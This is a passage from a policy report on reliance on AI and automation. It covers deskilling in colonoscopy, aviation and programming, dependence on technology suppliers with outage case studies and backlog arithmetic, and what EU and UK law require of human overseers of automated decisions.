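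In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory analysis. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

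The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a final rate between about 23 and 31 percent. A fall of five points is therefore possible, though one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had no chance to become dependent on it.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that abandons the tool, but most hospitals that buy one intend to keep using it.

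A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre with AI in half of its rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained a higher rate without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

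More worryingly, Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found in the same data that doctors had detected 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The *Reply to Henry and East* answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for the AI to make much difference, so the groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. The study did not assign patients at random, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The dispute shows that a stable adenoma detection rate would not prove that doctors had kept every skill that matters.

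*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together, the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese results provide weak evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy, and somewhat stronger evidence that some doctors work differently on days without AI.

### Pilots and manual flying

Aviation has much longer experience with automation. *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from the regional aviation safety group RASG-PA, reports that airline pilots use the autopilot for most of a flight. It cites data from three large airlines that showed an average of less than five minutes of manual flying.

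The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported a rise in manual handling errors in a 2013 alert to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations*, based on data from normal flights, incidents and accidents. The rise does not prove that lack of practice caused the errors, but the FAA considered the link plausible enough to encourage more manual flying. A later FAA document on manual flight cites a NASA study that found that pilots' cognitive skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, erode quickly without practice. A pilot who can still hold the aircraft steady may therefore have more trouble working out where it is and what has failed. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators lose knowledge as well as dexterity.

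Regulators responded mostly with advice. In May 2017 the FAA issued another alert, encouraging airlines to develop policies that keep pilots proficient in manual flight (Werfelman, 2017). The FAA also asked them to cover the subject in ground training, flight training and proficiency checks. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes further, saying every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually. It advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. The document is not binding, but it describes one way to meet the rules that require airlines to train pilots in manual flight.

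The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but wants airlines to assess carefully when it is safe, considering the weather, traffic, workload and crew experience. It also wants them to monitor flight data for signs that manual flying makes flights less precise. EASA found that some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. It decided that the risk did not justify a mandatory safety directive.

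In private flying, the FAA has told instructors to make sure during periodic reviews that pilots can fly by hand if the automation fails, according to AVweb's *FAA Wants GA Hand Flying Skills Checked*.

RASG-PA credits new cockpit technology with reducing fatal accidents, and EASA says automation has contributed substantially to flight safety. The loss of manual flying skills does not show that aviation would be safer with less automation. Regulators are trying to preserve those skills even though relying on automation most of the time has made flying safer.

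### Learning with AI assistance

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced colleagues risk losing. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers, most early in their careers, who had to use an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Some programmers who used it to understand the library, for example by asking for explanations, still learned well.

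The quiz covered one library and came minutes after the task, so it does not show how much either group would know after a year of work. The results still suggest that how people use an assistant matters at least as much as whether they have one.

The Norwegian trial covered a longer period. Its seven inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI and 39.5 percent with it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after the AI was removed. The rate was then 36.3 percent, but after adjustment for differences between patients it was almost the same as at the start, so the trainees had improved only while they were using the AI.

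It is less clear whether the AI held them back. The trainees' unaided examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, and one might expect the trainees to have improved in that time anyway. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group that trained without AI would have settled the question. Some trainees also performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

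Trainees have the most left to learn, yet they may be the group most likely to rely on AI. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every mark the AI made, while those in mid-career used it as a second check. Most of those late in their careers stopped using it because they found the false alarms distracting. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are.

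Studies of brain activity are weaker evidence of skill loss. Zhou describes an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less neural engagement than those who wrote without AI tools. Lower activity during a task may simply mean the task was easier. To show a loss of skill, researchers need to test what people can do afterwards without help.

### The calculator objection

Few people can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone minds, because calculators are cheap and reliable. By the same reasoning, a doctor who can no longer find polyps unaided has lost nothing of value if the AI is always available and finds more of them. Allan Tucker of Brunel University put this view bluntly in comments collected by the Science Media Centre: "who cares if more cancer is identified".

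The objection is right about many skills, but it fails when the tool can break down or make mistakes and people need the old skill to cope. A calculator almost never gives a wrong answer, and a rough estimate is enough to catch a mistyped number. In polyp detection, however, a doctor can check a spot the AI has marked by looking at it, but can find a growth the AI missed only by searching the bowel, which is the skill the AI has made less necessary.

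Suppose an AI marks 90 of every 100 growths, a doctor working alone finds 60, and their misses are independent. The doctor will find six of the ten growths that the AI misses, so together they find 96. If the doctor's skill declines until they find only 40 alone, they will find four of those ten, and the total will fall to 94.

| | Doctor finds 60 alone | Doctor finds 40 alone | Growths lost through deskilling |
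|---|---|---|---|
| AI working | 96 | 94 | 2 |
| AI unavailable | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The loss of skill does much more harm during an outage. But if outages affect only 1 examination in 100, they add an average of 0.2 missed growths per 100, while the AI's ordinary mistakes add about 2. A reliable backup server would prevent only the misses caused by outages.

The same table also partly supports the objection. Even with a deskilled doctor, patients are far better off with the AI than they were when a fully skilled doctor worked alone and found 60. Deskilling is therefore a reason to preserve some skill but a poor reason to reject the tool. That conclusion could change if the AI consistently misses one dangerous kind of growth that only a skilled doctor would notice.

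How much the loss of skill matters also depends on whether the work can wait. A hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy until its AI is running again. Bainbridge made the same distinction for industrial plants. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, the automatic system can do so without a skilled operator, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

### Skill as a shared resource

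An employer that automates a task saves money immediately, while the loss of skill may take years to appear and may harm someone else. Doctors, programmers and caseworkers change jobs, so an employer that pays to maintain their skills may be training its competitors' future staff. It can instead save that money and hope to hire people others have trained.

Suppose ten hospitals share the same pool of endoscopists. Regular practice without AI would cost each hospital €100,000 a year. Each hospital's spending would produce benefits worth €300,000, but these would be spread equally over all ten because the doctors move between them, so the hospital would get back only €30,000. No hospital would have a financial reason to start, although all would gain if every hospital took part. A professional body or regulator could solve the problem by requiring the same practice from everyone.

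The argument is weaker where an employer bears most of the harm from a failure. An airline that loses an aircraft suffers enormous damage, so it can expect to benefit from training its own pilots. But EASA found widely differing policies on manual flying, which suggests that this incentive does not lead airlines to agree on how much is enough, though some of the differences may reflect their routes and aircraft.

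The delay between automating work and losing the skill to do it makes the problem worse, even for an employer whose staff stay. A benefits agency that automates its assessments today still has caseworkers who remember how to do them, so its managers will at first see savings and no loss of quality. By the time those caseworkers retire, nobody may be left to teach their replacements, and the managers who chose to automate may have moved on.

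### Practice and tests without AI

The most direct remedy is to have people occasionally do the work themselves. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic and more expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training also has to cover general problem-solving strategies.

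van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have periodic sessions without AI and formal assessments. They also recommend teaching trainees to recognise serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. Mitchell and colleagues call on organisations that use AI agents to adopt procedures that preserve staff's professional skills, since supervising an agent does not give people the practice that doing the work would.

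Doctors who practise without AI on real patients are likely to miss more adenomas. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou describes, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. If a hospital turned the AI off for one patient in 20, it would miss adenomas that it would have found with AI in about eight of every 100 of those patients, or 0.4 per 100 patients overall. Maintaining a skill that protects everyone may justify this, but the patients whose adenomas are missed may not be the ones who benefit.

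It is uncertain how much turning AI off reduces adenoma detection. A three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference, with doctors detecting adenomas slightly more often without AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that a far larger American study, of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, found that AI raised detection at every skill level. A hospital should measure the benefit of AI among its own doctors before deciding how often to turn it off.

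A loss of skill is hard to detect in an individual doctor. To detect a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in one doctor's detection rate, at the usual levels of statistical significance and power, a hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI before the fall and 820 after it. The Polish study had an average of 76 per doctor across both periods combined. A hospital that judged its doctors on so few cases would often retrain doctors whose results had fallen by chance and overlook others whose skill had declined.

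Tests with known answers need far fewer cases. A hospital could show doctors recorded examinations in which experts have identified every visible growth, although this would not test how well the doctors handle the instrument. A benefits agency could give caseworkers closed files without the software's recommendation and compare their decisions with decisions that have been carefully reviewed. Neither test would affect patients or claimants, and both would mainly require staff time.

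A practice requirement can also become a formality. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log to stay attentive can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An hour of manual work each month may achieve just as little if it covers only easy cases, which the software already handles well. Regulators would do better to require evidence that staff can perform the tasks they would have to take over, including detecting the software's known errors. Requiring practice on tasks that nobody would need to take over would only waste time.

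## Processes that cannot run without the system

A caseworker may remember how to assess a claim by hand but be unable to do it because the claimant's records and the payment files exist only inside the software. The agency is then operationally dependent on the software. Unlike over-reliance and lost skill, which affect individual people, operational dependence affects an organisation or a whole sector. An agency whose staff question every recommendation may still have to close when the software stops working.

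Dependence can do harm even if the system never stops. When an agency discovers that its software is miscalculating benefits, it may have to choose between paying people the wrong amounts and paying nobody. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created to monitor risks that cross borders, lists a "kill switch" as one way for people to control AI. Managers will hesitate to use one if the process cannot continue without the system. Toronto, by contrast, could abandon its beach forecasts because it still had a laboratory test.

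### Forms of dependence

Some processes have no manual fallback. Even skilled schedulers at a large airline cannot reassign thousands of crew members by telephone after a storm, because there are too many flights to cover in the time available.

In other cases a rival product could do the work, but the organisation has no replacement supplier ready. To switch quickly, it would need a contract, data in a format the new system can read, trained staff and results from testing the system on the organisation's own cases.

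Dependence can also build up across a sector when many institutions use the same few suppliers. A bank may have a sensible plan to move to a second cloud company if its first one fails, but if fifty banks have the same plan, the second company may not have enough capacity for them all. No bank can see this problem alone because it does not know its competitors' contracts, so a regulator has to collect the information.

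A second supplier also helps less than it appears to if both rely on the same component. Two services that are each down 0.1 percent of the time, and fail independently, will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a shared component, they will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude. An office that kept one chatbot as a backup for the other could have lost both. Even when two AI suppliers stay online, their models may make the same mistakes.

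### The backlog after an outage

If a service receives 1,000 cases a day but can process only 300 by hand, its backlog grows by 700 cases each day the system is down. A five-day outage therefore leaves 3,500 cases waiting. If the restored system can handle 1,100 cases a day, it can process 100 old cases a day on top of the new ones, so clearing the backlog takes 35 days.

Clearing the backlog after an outage takes *d*(*a* − *m*) / (*c* − *a*) days, where *d* is the length of the outage in days, *a* is the number of cases that arrive each day, *m* is the number staff can process by hand each day, and *c* is the number the restored service can process each day. The backlog clears only if the restored service can process more cases each day than arrive.

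The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. One case that waits for one day counts as one case-day of delay.

| Scenario | Cases waiting when service returns | Days to clear them | Total delay in case-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3,500 | 35 | 70,000 |
| No manual processing | 5,000 | 50 | 137,500 |
| Spare capacity of 200 a day | 3,500 | 17.5 | 39,375 |
| Outage of two days | 1,400 | 14 | 11,200 |

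Manual processing handles only 30 percent of the cases but cuts the total delay by about half, because the service also recovers sooner. Shortening the outage helps most, because the total delay grows with the square of the outage's length. An outage half as long causes a quarter of the delay.

If staff take cases in the order they arrive, nobody in the first scenario waits more than about three and a half days. A delay that long would hardly matter for a parking permit, but it could kill a patient who needs a drug. If no more than 300 of each day's cases are urgent, staff could process all the urgent ones by hand, provided they can identify them without the software.

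These figures are probably optimistic, because people who hear nothing will call or apply again, and staff will have to type handwritten records into the system once it returns. A second outage within the 35 days would add to the remaining backlog.

### CrowdStrike and the outages of 2025

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers who used its software to protect Windows computers. The software runs deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had installed it could no longer start, so they could not download a correction. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Microsoft estimated the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

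The damage was disproportionate to that percentage because large organisations in critical sectors had bought the same product. Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. In England the outage disrupted a records system used by most family doctors. Practices stayed open by using paper records and handwritten prescriptions, but they worked more slowly.

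Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Most of its competitors recovered sooner. Delta said the software it used to match crews to flights could not keep up with the number of changes, even after the computers were working again. This was a backlog problem like the one in the example above. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own technology for the slow recovery. Both explanations may be partly right, since a customer can prolong an outage that its supplier caused.

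CrowdStrike's product made no decisions about passengers or patients. An organisation can therefore test a decision system thoroughly and still lose it to a fault in software that nobody thought of as part of the process.

Later outages also began with routine or automated maintenance. OpenAI traced a long disruption of ChatGPT on June 10, 2025 to an operating system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, caused about 15 hours of disruption for customers, including Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority. The program that maintained the internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases had left an address blank and could not repair it, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

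### The outages of November 2026

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe a run of failures within a single week:

- Microsoft's email and other workplace tools failed on November 11. The outage affected more than 450 million users, according to McMillan (2026), in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*.
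- On November 13 a network malfunction at the FAA stopped flights across the United States from taking off for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug that delayed customers' transactions on November 16.
- Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that these outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, reported the following week, was a separate event.

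The clearest link to AI is indirect. AI tools had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to install patches to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems failed to restart after this patching, but the NSA described the work as scheduled maintenance.

The rush to patch is likely to continue. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, notes that the security company Palo Alto Networks listed 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May update, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for July concludes that financial firms will have to patch faster and more often however AI develops, which will cause more errors and increase the risk of disruption. Firms cannot avoid this risk by patching slowly,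 because attackers can also use AI to find the flaws.

### What financial regulators require

Finance has some of the most detailed rules on operational dependence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Under the act, a firm that buys technology from a supplier remains responsible for meeting its own duties, and it must consider whether a new contract would leave it with a supplier it could not easily replace.

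British firms must identify their important business services and set a limit on the disruption each can tolerate. Since March 31, 2025, they have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. If the limit for the service in the backlog example were 2,000 waiting cases, the backlog would exceed it on the third day of the outage. To stay within it, managers would need to restore the system faster or process more cases by hand.

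Both jurisdictions also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisory authorities published a first list of 19 suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that oversight of the first four began on July 13, 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury named five more in November. Financial firms that use these suppliers must still do their own checks and contingency planning, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

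| Rules | Mapping | Testing | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, for financial firms | Keep a register of technology contracts and identify the systems behind each critical function | Test continuity plans at least once a year; selected firms also face simulated attacks at least every three years | Keep documented and tested exit plans for services that support critical functions |
| UK rules for financial firms | Map the people, technology and suppliers behind each important service | Test whether the service stays within its disruption limit | Plan for both an orderly exit and a sudden one from important suppliers |
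| UK rules for critical third parties | Map the resources behind their services to the financial sector within 12 months of designation | Run regular tests of severe but plausible disruption | Prepare for the end of a service, including the return of customers' data |

An exit plan and a fallback solve different problems. A bank may need many months to move a major system to another cloud company, so an exit plan is little help in a five-day outage. The plan is useful when a supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices sharply or withdraws a product. AI companies regularly retire older models, so their customers need to be able to test and install replacements routinely.

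Dependence weakens the EU's power over suppliers. The authorities can fine a supplier for refusing to provide information, but not for ignoring their recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. The supplier knows that if the firms cannot operate without it, such an order would cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent.

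### Dependence on AI suppliers

The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers provided a third of firms' AI applications. The three most frequently named suppliers in each category accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers firms reported, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers. These shares measure how often firms named a supplier, not how many important services would stop without it, and the market has changed a great deal since 2024.

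British regulators have no separate rules for critical AI suppliers. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Treasury could designate an AI company on the same grounds as any other supplier (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. In April its chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the designation powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal (2026), *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The Treasury made its first designations within three months. Three of the first four companies designated, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop AI models as well as renting out computers.

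The Bank of England's July report describes three scenarios for how AI could affect cyber risk. Even in the best, where defenders stay ahead of attackers, firms may come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and repair flaws. In the middle one, the largest firms defend themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier, or the supplier's decision to shut down as a precaution, disrupts many institutions at once. In the worst, suppliers may be unable to help all their customers at the same time. The scenarios are illustrative, and the Bank does not assign them probabilities.

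The Bank is considering a remedy called a "stand-in facility", a separate system that would provide a minimum level of service while a firm rebuilds its own. It also plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). If the test makes several firms turn to the same substitute at once, it could reveal dependence that their separate plans don't show.

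International guidance is looser. In its June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) described firms testing whether critical operations would stay within agreed limits in severe but plausible scenarios, including some involving AI. According to the law firm Linklaters, the FSB's proposed practice on outside AI suppliers covers supply chains, supplier concentration and business continuity, among other subjects. The final report has 12 "sound practices" (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*). The FSB said during the consultation that it did not intend them as an international standard. GFMA (2026), an association of financial firms, supported the proposals but asked supervisors not to turn them into prescriptive requirements. Flexible guidance suits a technology that changes quickly, but a firm could follow it in good faith without ever rehearsing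 the loss of its main AI supplier.

In a letter to G20 ministers, FSB chair Andrew Bailey asked firms and technology suppliers to plan for disruption that hits several firms or a shared technology at the same time (Martin, 2026, in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

### Reliable suppliers and expensive fallbacks

A large cloud company can afford better engineers, more data centres and faster repairs than most of its customers, so moving to it may reduce the total number of outages. But the remaining outages affect all its customers at once.

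If ten banks of equal size each use their own small supplier, and each supplier fails on two days a year, the banks lose 20 bank-days a year between them. If all ten use one large supplier that fails on one day a year, they lose only 10. But all ten are then down together every year, whereas with independent small suppliers, three or more banks would be down on the same day only about once in 140 years, and customers could usually pay with a card from another bank. This somewhat overstates the advantage of small suppliers, because in practice several of them may rent computers from the same cloud company.

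When institutions can cover for one another, a regulator should consider simultaneous failures as well as the average failure rate. When they cannot do so, as when each hospital holds its own patients' records, the more reliable supplier is usually the better choice even if every institution uses it.

The cost of fallbacks is a stronger objection. In the backlog example, being able to process 300 cases a day by hand prevents 67,500 case-days of delay in a five-day outage, or 13,500 a year if such an outage happens once every five years. If each day of delay costs a claimant €10, the fallback is worth €135,000 a year. If one person can process ten cases a day, the agency needs 30 people, and paying them to stand by would cost far more than €135,000 a year. Training 30 employees who normally do other work might be affordable. If a day's delay costs €1,000, as it might in urgent medical care,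 the same fallback is worth €13.5 million a year, and even paying staff to stand by may be worthwhile.

The burden also falls harder on small firms, which the Bank of England says have fewer specialists and less money to absorb the cost of faster patching. The Bank sees a case for shared defences. These are cheaper, but they create another common dependency. British regulators are also seeking views until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If they charge the suppliers, the suppliers may pass some of the cost on to the banks that depend on them.

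## What laws require of human overseers

The usual safeguard in laws on automated decisions is a person who can question or reverse the system's output. The EU's GDPR limits the decisions that software may make alone and lets people ask for a human review. The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and requires deployers to assign people to do so. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate some medical software as a device if a doctor can check the reasons for its advice.

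Human involvement takes software out of the stricter rules under the GDPR and the FDA's policy, whereas the AI Act makes human oversight one of the requirements for systems already under its strict rules. Regulators have more reason to doubt a claim that a person is in charge when it would exempt the organisation from stricter rules.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects.

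An organisation may still let software decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, as is likely in tax or welfare, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify them. A benefit claimant's right to human review may therefore depend on national law, while a bank's customer can rely on the GDPR directly.

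Many disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee refuses a loan because of it. The agency could say it only produced a number, and the bank could say a person decided. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling makes it harder for two organisations to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them, but they can still argue about how strongly the lender relied on the score.

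Article 22 sets no standard of accuracy. If a bank's model rejects 20 percent of creditworthy applicants, and a loan officer properly considers each file but agrees with the model, the article does not apply. Under the regulation's preamble, organisations should reduce errors and prevent discrimination, but the preamble is not binding on its own. The article mainly protects people from automated decisions made without a hearing, and addresses error only indirectly. A successful challenge also corrects one decision and leaves the underlying rule in place, as happened with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt.

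### The British replacement

In February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement into the statute. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

Article 22B keeps tight limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. For most other decisions, Article 22C replaces the prohibition with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

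An EU lender can refuse loans automatically only under one of the three exceptions. A British lender that uses only ordinary financial data can generally do so if it provides the safeguards. The British approach moves the protection from before the decision to after it. That may be enough for someone refused a second credit card, but someone who would lose a week's income needs the error caught before the payment stops.

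Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could rule out a ten-second review, or they could declare a weak form of review sufficient, in which case the safeguards in Article 22C would no longer apply to decisions reviewed that way.

### How regulators judge meaningful involvement

European data protection authorities have long said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", but neither they nor the courts have fully defined what that requires. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, breaks the question down into the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation. In May 2026 the EDPS published a more practical tool for EU institutions, its *Checklist on human intervention on automated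 decision-making (ADM)*.

A reviewer first needs information that the software lacks. In one example from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In others, a misplaced comma makes an amount look fraudulent, or an address is missing because the authorities are protecting it. The regulator warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider such facts.

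The mistakes in these examples all stand out once somebody looks at the file, but other mistakes do not. A loan officer who reads one self-employed cleaner's application cannot tell that the model overestimates the risk of default for all such cleaners. To find that error, the lender has to compare predictions with outcomes over many cases, which no individual reviewer can do.

Reviewers also need to form their own view. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, addressed this in a report of September 14, 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the committee does not regard a person's mere presence as meaningful involvement. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. According to the Dutch draft, one way to test this is to have reviewers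 decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answers and then compare their decisions with those answers.

The regulators' advice on scores is inconsistent. The EDPS wants systems to display confidence scores with their outputs. The Dutch regulator describes an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt it after an algorithm gives the applicant a 9. An impression is harder to justify than a number, even if the number is wrong. In an earlier experiment, displaying a system's confidence also failed to protect clinicians from bad advice. An organisation could therefore make its reviewers less independent by following the checklist.

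The Dutch regulator sets no minimum review time because some decisions need longer than others. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. Dividing the length of a shift by the number of cases can show that a claim of meaningful oversight is implausible. For example, a caseworker who reviews 240 cases in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, including opening the file.

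Formal authority to override a system is also not enough if staff are afraid to use it. When Polish job centres introduced a profiling algorithm, the system recorded every correction, according to the staff handbook. A trainer warned staff that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. The EDPS recommends that operators have authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on their judgment in the time available.

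Regulators also need evidence that human oversight works. Both the EDPS and the Dutch regulator suggest tracking how often staff override the system. They also propose planting errors, which is more informative because the organisation can count how many of them staff catch. The Dutch draft, which calls this mystery shopping, also suggests mixing randomly chosen people into the group that an algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers cannot assume every case is suspicious.

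The EDPS also recommends auditing a sample of decisions, and gives 10 percent as an example. If a system makes 5,000 decisions and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, an audit of 500 random decisions has about a 61 percent chance of finding no serious errors. A sample that shows how staff normally work can therefore easily miss a rare but dangerous fault.

Neither document creates a legal test. The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment and warns organisations not to treat it as proof of compliance. But it also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, an organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with those risks.

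The parliamentary committee approaches oversight more as a matter of rights than of safety, because its central concerns include equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. It recommends an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and a statutory oversight body, but none of these recommendations is law yet.

### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a person makes the final decision and whether or not the system uses personal data. It can cover a program that reads X-rays for a radiologist, even though the radiologist's involvement would normally keep the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses including exam scoring, software that sorts CVs, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport.

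The Act contains an exemption that can favor systems with human involvement. A system with a listed use may be exempt from high-risk classification if, for example, it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment and does not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see.

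Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Because accuracy is a separate requirement, a provider should not use human oversight to excuse an inaccurate model.

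This purpose is broader than that of discrimination or privacy law. It covers a wrong diagnosis that would harm any patient, and it also covers discrimination and privacy, because both involve fundamental rights. It is less clear whether it covers a wrongly stopped benefit, because the loss is financial, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises an entitlement to social security.

Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The provider must enable each of them "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much is enough.

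Overseers must be able to understand an AI system's relevant capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, but they must state its performance for specific groups, such as children, only "when appropriate". A provider that gives only one overall figure might therefore claim to have complied.

The Act requires awareness of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. It does not require anyone to show that overseers resist this tendency. A provider could try to satisfy the requirement with a warning in the manual, which is weak protection.

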